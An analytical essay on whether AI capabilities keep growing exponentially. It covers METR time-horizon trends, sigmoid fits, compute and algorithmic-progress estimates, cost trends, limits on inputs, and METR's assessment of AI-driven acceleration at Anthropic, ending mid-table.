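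### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Growth that will eventually stop can look exactly like growth that will continue. The table compares a horizon that doubles every period with two S-shaped curves that start at the same value and pace but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
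| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four periods, the lowest value is 13% below the highest. METR's uncertainty intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, so its measurements would not be precise enough to distinguish these curves until the sixth period or later. By then, the curve with the lower ceiling is more than a third of the way to it.

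METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data, partly because tiny differences in measurements from the early part of a curve produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling. METR has also seen no sign of the growth slowing, so it argues that an S-curve fits poorly. But a good fit to the early part doesn't rule out a ceiling, which weakens the case for an unlimited exponential too.

### The argument that the bend has already come

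Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data contained a slowdown. They took the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid:

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The horizon grows by the most minutes per month at the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues found that this point had come on 6 June 2025, whereas METR's earlier sigmoid fit put it far in the future.

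The new fit had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But the two curves were fitted differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% miss adds 0.25 to the total for a model with a 5-minute horizon and 256 for one with a 160-minute horizon. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and in 2025 those models happened to lie close to a straight line in minutes, which is how the middle of a sigmoid looks.

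Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and another of their results shows how unfair it can be. They also fitted a more flexible exponential, which can match METR's simpler one almost exactly if one of its terms shrinks towards zero, so it should have done at least as well. Its squared error in minutes was more than eight times as large, because they had fitted it to predict the chance of success on each task rather than to minimise that error.

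Their second argument is about causes. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers add to it:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

On one account, base models and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. In the fitted curves, growth started to slow on 21 November 2024 for base models and was projected to start slowing on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and the rapid early growth of reasoning hid the slowdown.

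Ge and colleagues also prove that if several technologies arrive at regular intervals and multiply each other's effects, the total grows exponentially at first. It then grows at a falling percentage rate until the last technology passes its inflection, and after that it levels off. So growth can stay exponential for a long time even if every method eventually stops yielding gains. Whether it continues depends on whether someone finds the next method in time, and we can't tell that from a curve fitted to past horizons.

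### What later models did to these forecasts

The single sigmoid is easy to test because its ceiling must be twice the horizon on the inflection date. The forum user tdko lists METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have been near 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection date in early June, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's newer tasks than on the old ones. Raising the ceiling by 55% puts it at a little over five hours.

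METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR researcher David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The bottom of that interval is almost exactly at the sigmoid's adjusted ceiling, so Opus 4.6 alone was strong evidence against the curve but did not quite rule it out.

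Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, exceeded the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and even 8.5 hours is well over the ceiling. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the estimate gives little information about how far above 16 hours the model might be.

The version with two technologies is harder to reject. Its predictions nearly matched METR's seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, seven-month doublings reach about 6.7 hours on that date, or around 10 hours on the newer tasks. Mythos Preview's interval includes 10 hours. With reasoning just past its midpoint, it could at most double the total again, and base models would add only their remaining growth.

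METR has since built a suite of longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from it in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons still double every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about four times the level at which the two-technology curve was due to flatten. That curve is based on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a plateau in the months when the curve predicted one.

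Ge and colleagues had presented their paper as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. They were partly right about that, because the seven-month doubling forecast also failed, but it failed by underestimating these models.

OpenAI has published evidence about Ge and colleagues' claim that base models had levelled off. It measured the models' perplexity before any training in reasoning. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts unseen text better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That matches what Ge and colleagues inferred from horizons alone. However, the base models improved again starting with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

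A sigmoid can't flatten and then climb again, so if the figures are right, base models have had at least two periods of growth. But the measurement is less reliable because OpenAI changed how it divides text into units after GPT-4 and had little unseen text to test on. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether 2026 brought a further acceleration

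Some observers thought progress had sped up again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. On Anthropic's own index, the AECI, Mythos Preview delivered about six months' worth of progress in two months. But outsiders estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161 points, which was close to the existing trend.

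In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the faster pace. Anthropic might have been catching up after falling below the trend, or the result might have been a fluke. The company might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. Models might have learned general skills that make long tasks much easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's own researchers much faster. Todd found catching up and a large training run the most plausible explanations, and neither would sustain the faster pace.

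A reader commented that the two indexes disagreed less than Todd supposed. The estimate of 161 came from converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so both comparisons used the same data. Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend depended on the conversion. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus treated the model's position near the ECI trend as a reason for calm. He added that much of the recent gain in programming probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. If so, the trend might still continue, but forecasters would have to consider how much more such tools can improve performance.

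Later releases provide a better test than any single model. A straight line that starts from GPT-5's 150 ECI points and rises by 15 a year reaches about 169 by mid-November 2026. The record at that time was 174, according to Globaia. That is five points above the line, or four months of progress at that rate, but the interval around one model's score can be 12 points wide. A second acceleration on the ECI is therefore possible but not established.

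METR's time horizons have kept growing at the faster pace that began around 2024, with no clear sign that the doubling time is getting shorter. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR calculated in January.

The evidence is less favourable for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the November results as exponential progress where a computer can check success and weaker performance where it can't. Progress also looks less dramatic on the 80% horizon. In February 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster doubling time, noted that the 80% horizon had risen steeply until o3 and then returned to roughly its earlier slope. Opus 4.6 stood out on the 50% chart but lay on the straight line through o3 and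 GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning had given models a large one-off gain.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of a slowdown have a mixed record. During 2024, many people said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was reaching its limits. Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early that year. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that these people were right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI. But they were wrong to expect overall capability to stall too, because developers were about to get large gains from reasoning.

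The post on *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for a different reason. It forecast that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to 7 during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. By November 2026 the 50% horizon showed no sign of this, though the forecast runs through 2027. Even a temporary acceleration would leave a lasting gain, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every 7 months.

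METR's March 2025 projection now looks too slow. METR expected that, with time horizons doubling every seven months, agents would be able to handle a wide range of week-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2029. If the reported figures are right, models reached a 50% horizon of about a week before the end of 2026, although on tasks that are mostly easy to check.

The January 2026 doubling times, which come from models released up to then, can be tested in the same way. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours. By early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the seven-month rate would have given a horizon of about 14 hours, the 131-day rate 25 and the 89-day rate 48. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is closest to the 89-day figure. One model measured on a changed set of tasks isn't enough to choose between 89 and 131 days, but it is evidence against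 using the seven-month rate for short-term forecasts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI systems automating programming, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

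The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to average over categories of prediction, which gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have been more flattering to them, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The scenario's most striking error was to predict that the 80% horizon would double in less and less time, passing four hours at the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August 2025, tdko called this strong evidence against the prediction and doubted that any model would be eight times better by December. No model was that much better by then, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes on the same tasks.

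People who predicted that the trend would bend upward or downward have mostly been early or wrong. A straight line on a logarithmic chart has predicted progress well if it started recently enough, but that record covers less than three years. A straight line also can't predict changes in the rate of progress, which matter most. Someone who extended the 2019–2023 trend would have missed the acceleration of 2024, and someone extending the current trend could miss the next change.

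### How the same trend leads to different dates

The group behind *AI 2027* has moved its dates several times. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, the December 2025 version forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because the group took more account of limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The group defines an automated coder as a system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

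Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported shorter forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, so 11 doublings separate them. They take five years at 5.5 months each, or about three years and eight months at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement from three years of work to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Even with both changes, 11 doublings at 4 months each, starting in February 2026, end in late 2029. For the horizon to reach a work-year in mid-2028, the doublings have to get shorter along the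 way.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the choice of threshold and the shape of the curve huge weaknesses of the method. They aren't sure which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the doubling times should shorten, and different answers lead to vastly different dates.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

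The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% that this would happen by November.

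They then tried several simple extrapolations and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence, because several of the methods start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own work. Even allowing for the different milestones, the forecast's move from 2031 to 2027 within a year shows how much these dates depend on the latest piece of evidence.

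Other forecasters accept much the same measurements but expect a longer wait. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought something like artificial general intelligence would arrive in three to four years if current trends continued, and could arrive in one to two if they accelerated. The post on METR's faster doubling time gives a median of three years. Wildeford's median, when GPT-5 came out, was 2033.

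Varying the threshold and the doubling time is enough to produce a range this wide. The table shows when models would reach three possible thresholds at three constant doubling times, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Threshold, in human working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | mid-2027 | early 2028 | about the end of 2030 |
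| One year | mid-2028 | early 2030 | early 2038 |
| 100 years | mid-2030 | early 2034 | mid-2051 |

Making the threshold 100 times as demanding delays the forecast date by only two years at the current pace, but by 13 years if doublings slow to one every two years. The difference between forecasts for the late 2020s and those near 2050 therefore comes more from assumptions about pace than from any disagreement about present models. People who expect a slow pace usually argue that companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computation. Those who expect a date before 2028 usually assume that doubling times will shrink.

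Todd gives the main argument for shorter doubling times. A model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so each doubling would require less new skill than the one before. One of his readers replied that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can complete a feature in a few weeks can't yet guide a large project for years. If the reader is right, long tasks require abilities that shorter ones don't, and doubling times could just as well become longer.

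Both sides also assume that an AI with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks could do the actual work. Naam rejects that assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, even a correct forecast of the benchmark would give too early a date for when AI can do that work.

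## What each increment costs and whether the inputs can keep growing

Capability can rise at a steady rate while the resources used to achieve it multiply. If sceptics are right that companies can't keep increasing those resources so quickly, how much the trend slows will depend on how much of each gain came from extra computation rather than better methods.

### A fixed gain for each tenfold rise in compute

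Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Better methods get more out of each calculation, so researchers also use "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company uses five times as much compute and its methods become six times as efficient, its effective compute is 30 times as large.

Ho and colleagues described the link between training compute, *F*, and capability, *C*, with a simple formula:

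C = k · ln(F) + b

The value of *b* rises as methods improve, and *k* determines how much extra compute raises the score. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models. Models in each family share a training recipe but used different amounts of compute. One unit of the score equals about 24 ECI points, so each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 9.2 ECI points.

The average new record score since GPT-4 added 1.6 points. At this rate of return, a step of that size takes about 50% more effective compute than the previous model had. Ten steps of equal size on the chart take 55 times as much compute as the starting model had, and 20 steps take 3,000 times as much.

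The next table shows the yearly gain if training compute grows fivefold or only twofold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | ECI points a year, compute growing 5 times | ECI points a year, compute growing 2 times | Fall in the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
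| None | 6.4 | 2.8 | 57% |
| 3 times | 10.8 | 7.2 | 34% |
| 6 times | 13.6 | 9.9 | 27% |
| 16 times | 17.5 | 13.9 | 21% |

Slower compute growth lowers the yearly gain by 3.7 points in every row, but this matters less when algorithms improve quickly. At five points per doubling, the 80% time horizon in the sixfold row would grow about 4-fold a year instead of 6.6-fold. These numbers are rough because *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so a tenfold rise in compute could add about 7 to 11 points.

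Returns look worse on a test with a maximum score. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). With the developer and period held fixed, ten times as much compute raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with 100 times and 91% with 1,000 times. The third tenfold increase adds less than half as many percentage points as the first but takes 100 times as much extra compute.

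### Which inputs have grown

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. Developers use this capacity to run models and test ideas as well as to train new models.

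Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. But their comparison over time begins with Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data up to September 2023, although GPT-4 was already out. Their reported 5,000-fold rise in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 therefore exaggerates growth at the real frontier. Their data also end in March 2025. They calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which leaves out much of the compute developers now use to teach models to reason.

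GPT-5's capability is hard to explain by training compute alone. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it is about 13 ECI points ahead in Ho and colleagues' scores. By their formula, a gain that large with no extra compute would require methods to become 28 times as efficient within about half a year. More likely, the formula omits something. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons before answering, so part of the gain came from different training and from more computation on each question.

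This second input, inference compute, is the calculation a model performs when people use it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed, so higher inference spending accounts for roughly half of the measured progress. The effect was much smaller for competition mathematics and for the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models there without making each answer much more expensive.

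Data and staff have also become expensive. Epoch AI notes in a newsletter post on software progress that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, though many of them sell or maintain products. Training a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

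### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from about 2 to 60 times a year. They measure different things.

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Gains from known innovations in training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Frontier models' capability across many benchmarks, adjusted for compute | about 6 times |
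| Least compute that reaches a score someone has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The first two estimates cover only pretraining. The third includes some of the gains from later training, such as teaching models to reason, but counts little of the compute behind them, so it can overstate how fast methods improved.

The last row measures catch-up, or how little compute developers need to repeat an earlier achievement. They know the score is reachable, and they can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The saving looks so large because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A company trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to copy, so catch-up rates are better evidence of how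 quickly a capability spreads than of how fast the frontier will move.

Catch-up estimates also depend heavily on a few models. For each level of capability, a researcher fits a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The resulting estimates of yearly improvement range from about 2 times to 30,000 times, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most is close to 60. Short gaps between releases can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, a year's improvement would be more than 200 million times.

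Epoch AI's newsletter post gives a best guess of 10 times a year once later training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. With compute growing fivefold, the same formula forecasts a gain of 9 ECI points a year at a rate of 2 and 22 points at a rate of 50.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested which innovations had made training more efficient by replacing a small modern language model's components one at a time with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the change to the basic design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Small gains in efficiency therefore don't necessarily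 compound in full.

The biggest gain came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began replacing an earlier design, the LSTM, in 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, and in experiments it was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

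When an algorithm's advantage over another grows with scale, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything, just by building larger models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so whether the same models appear to show exponential progress or none depends on the baseline.

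If most algorithmic progress works this way, slower growth in compute would reduce the yearly gain by more than the earlier table shows. If all of the algorithmic gain rises and falls with compute growth, a slowdown from fivefold to twofold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from 13.6 ECI points to 5.9, instead of to 9.9.

That is an extreme case, and the evidence for it is limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to several orders of magnitude more compute. The study stops in 2023 and doesn't test better data or reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's post, better data more easily explains why capabilities improved over the year before the post appeared without much growth in training compute.

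*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, also gives data a large role. It estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to fitting software to particular chips. Gains from fitting software to chips have a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully used. Analysts may also count these gains twice, as better algorithms and as more compute.

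As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software optimisation and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show how a large saving can arise without a single major discovery.

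### Cheaper for the same capability, dearer for the best

*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of 3 of that decline, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

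Suppose running a test on the best model costs $10 today. By these estimates, next year the same score would cost $1 to $2, and the new best score would cost $30 to $180. A company with a fixed budget would still benefit from progress, but it could no longer afford the best score.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token (a short piece of text) at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (plausible range about 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models hardly changed. The fall came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and half of it occurred in two months. From January to July 2026, the price at fixed capability did not fall.

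The two results differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers models across the whole market. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the cost of a whole test, including the extra text that reasoning models produce. When Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, he could not establish a decline. He could not rule one out either, because his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate a 13-fold fall per year.

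Zhu's estimate also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. Removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods it roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability.

### When the inputs might run short

Forecasters who expect a slowdown usually put it between about 2027 and 2032. Those who give the earliest dates assume that cheap gains from reinforcement learning will run out, while those who give later dates point to limits on money, electricity, chips and researchers.

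Money is the easiest limit to calculate. Computing hardware gives about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so increasing training compute fivefold each year requires spending to grow about 3.8-fold each year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, the equivalent run in four years would cost about $219 billion. If compute only doubled each year, that later run would cost about $5.6 billion.

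Electricity and chip production also limit how far the inputs can be multiplied. At the rate of chip sales in early 2025, AI chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use over 40%. In early 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could have made perhaps five times as many by taking capacity from phones and other products. Making 50 times as many would have required a huge factory-building programme.

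*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes the fast early growth to chip-making capacity and text that already existed. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Developers also had huge amounts of digital text they had not yet used. Companies can draw on such reserves only once, and then have to build new capacity. There are already signs of strain. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's services were failing often, and its attempts to free up computing capacity had accidentally made its programming tool worse at least three times.

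Revenue could pay for further growth if it keeps rising fast enough. In early 2025, leading AI companies' revenue was more than quadrupling each year, slightly faster than the 3.8-fold growth in spending that the calculation requires. But revenue was then a little over $10 billion a year, and four more years of quadrupling would take it to about $2.6 trillion, which would mean that AI had already changed a large part of the economy. Investors can cover any shortfall in revenue for a while if they expect this to happen, so the pace of spending depends on their confidence as well as on the technology.

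A stronger reply is that better algorithms could make up for much of a slowdown in compute growth. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year regardless of compute growth, four years of compute doubling annually would add 40 ECI points, compared with 54 if compute grew fivefold a year. The frontier would end up only about a year behind where faster compute growth would have put it, with a training run that costs one thirty-ninth as much. If all algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, the slower path adds only 23 points and leaves the frontier more than two years behind. Progress would continue even then, so the input limits are better evidence that progress will slow than that it will stop.

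The first of these cases assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements at the same rate. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending or their research staff, though AI systems might take over much of the research work. Researchers also need computation for large experiments, because many methods that look good in small trials fail in large ones. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of larger models.

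## Whether better models speed up the next improvement

If better models speed up further development, this research feedback could replace some of the growth in staff and spending. But it can keep progress going by itself only if each model speeds up research more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

### When feedback sustains itself

Suppose capability improves in equal steps. Each step makes research *s* times as fast, but the next step takes *d* times as much work as the last, so it takes *d*/*s* times as long. If *s* is larger than *d*, steps come faster and faster, even if the company adds no researchers or chips. If *s* is smaller, steps come more and more slowly unless the company keeps adding researchers and chips.

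The table shows how many months each step takes in three invented cases. "Inputs" are the company's staff and computing capacity.

| Step | *s* = 1.5, *d* = 1.35, fixed inputs | *s* = 1.2, *d* = 1.5, fixed inputs | *s* = 1.2, *d* = 1.5, inputs growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 23.4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 29.3 | 7.8 |
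| 10 | 4.6 | 89.4 | 6.9 |

In the first case, the feedback sustains itself. In the second, it is too weak to do so, and the tenth step takes more than seven years. The third case has the same weak feedback, but the company increases its inputs by 50% a year. That growth alone would just offset the rising difficulty and keep every step at 12 months, so with AI's help the steps get shorter.

The third case looks almost the same as the first for five steps, but its steps settle at about 6.6 months because shorter steps leave less time for inputs to grow between them. Once the steps settle, the pace is 1/(1 − *r*) times the pace without AI, where *r* = ln(*s*)/ln(*d*) is the strength of the feedback loop. Here *r* is 0.45, so the pace is 1.8 times as fast. The loop sustains itself only if *r* is at least 1, so a company can double its pace with AI and still slow down as soon as its budget stops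 growing.

In the first case, each step takes 10% less time than the one before. The total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so infinitely many steps would fit into ten years. In practice, the steps could not keep shrinking, because the fiftieth would take about two days, which is too short to train and test a large model. If no step can take less than two months, the steps stop shrinking at about the eighteenth, and progress continues at six steps a year. In addition, *s* falls once AI has taken over most of the work it can speed up, and *d* rises if the easier ideas run out. These limits rule out infinite progress but still allow a few very fast years.

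### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether better models speed up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

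In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of employees. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

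METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were about 1.3 times or 3 times, and they disagreed among themselves. METR had not expected this result, because it reasoned that progress has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

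METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out one other explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Employees said AI mostly helped human researchers and did little research on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

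Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that this evidence makes a stronger case than the published numbers. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

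METR took no payment for the work, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration came from AI, though none of this suggests that METR invented the acceleration.

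Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it stood against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it gave the growth of each input alongside the growth in capability.

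### How the choice of models and dates changes the result

Anthropic and METR have published several estimates of the acceleration. The system cards in the table are the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card of Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
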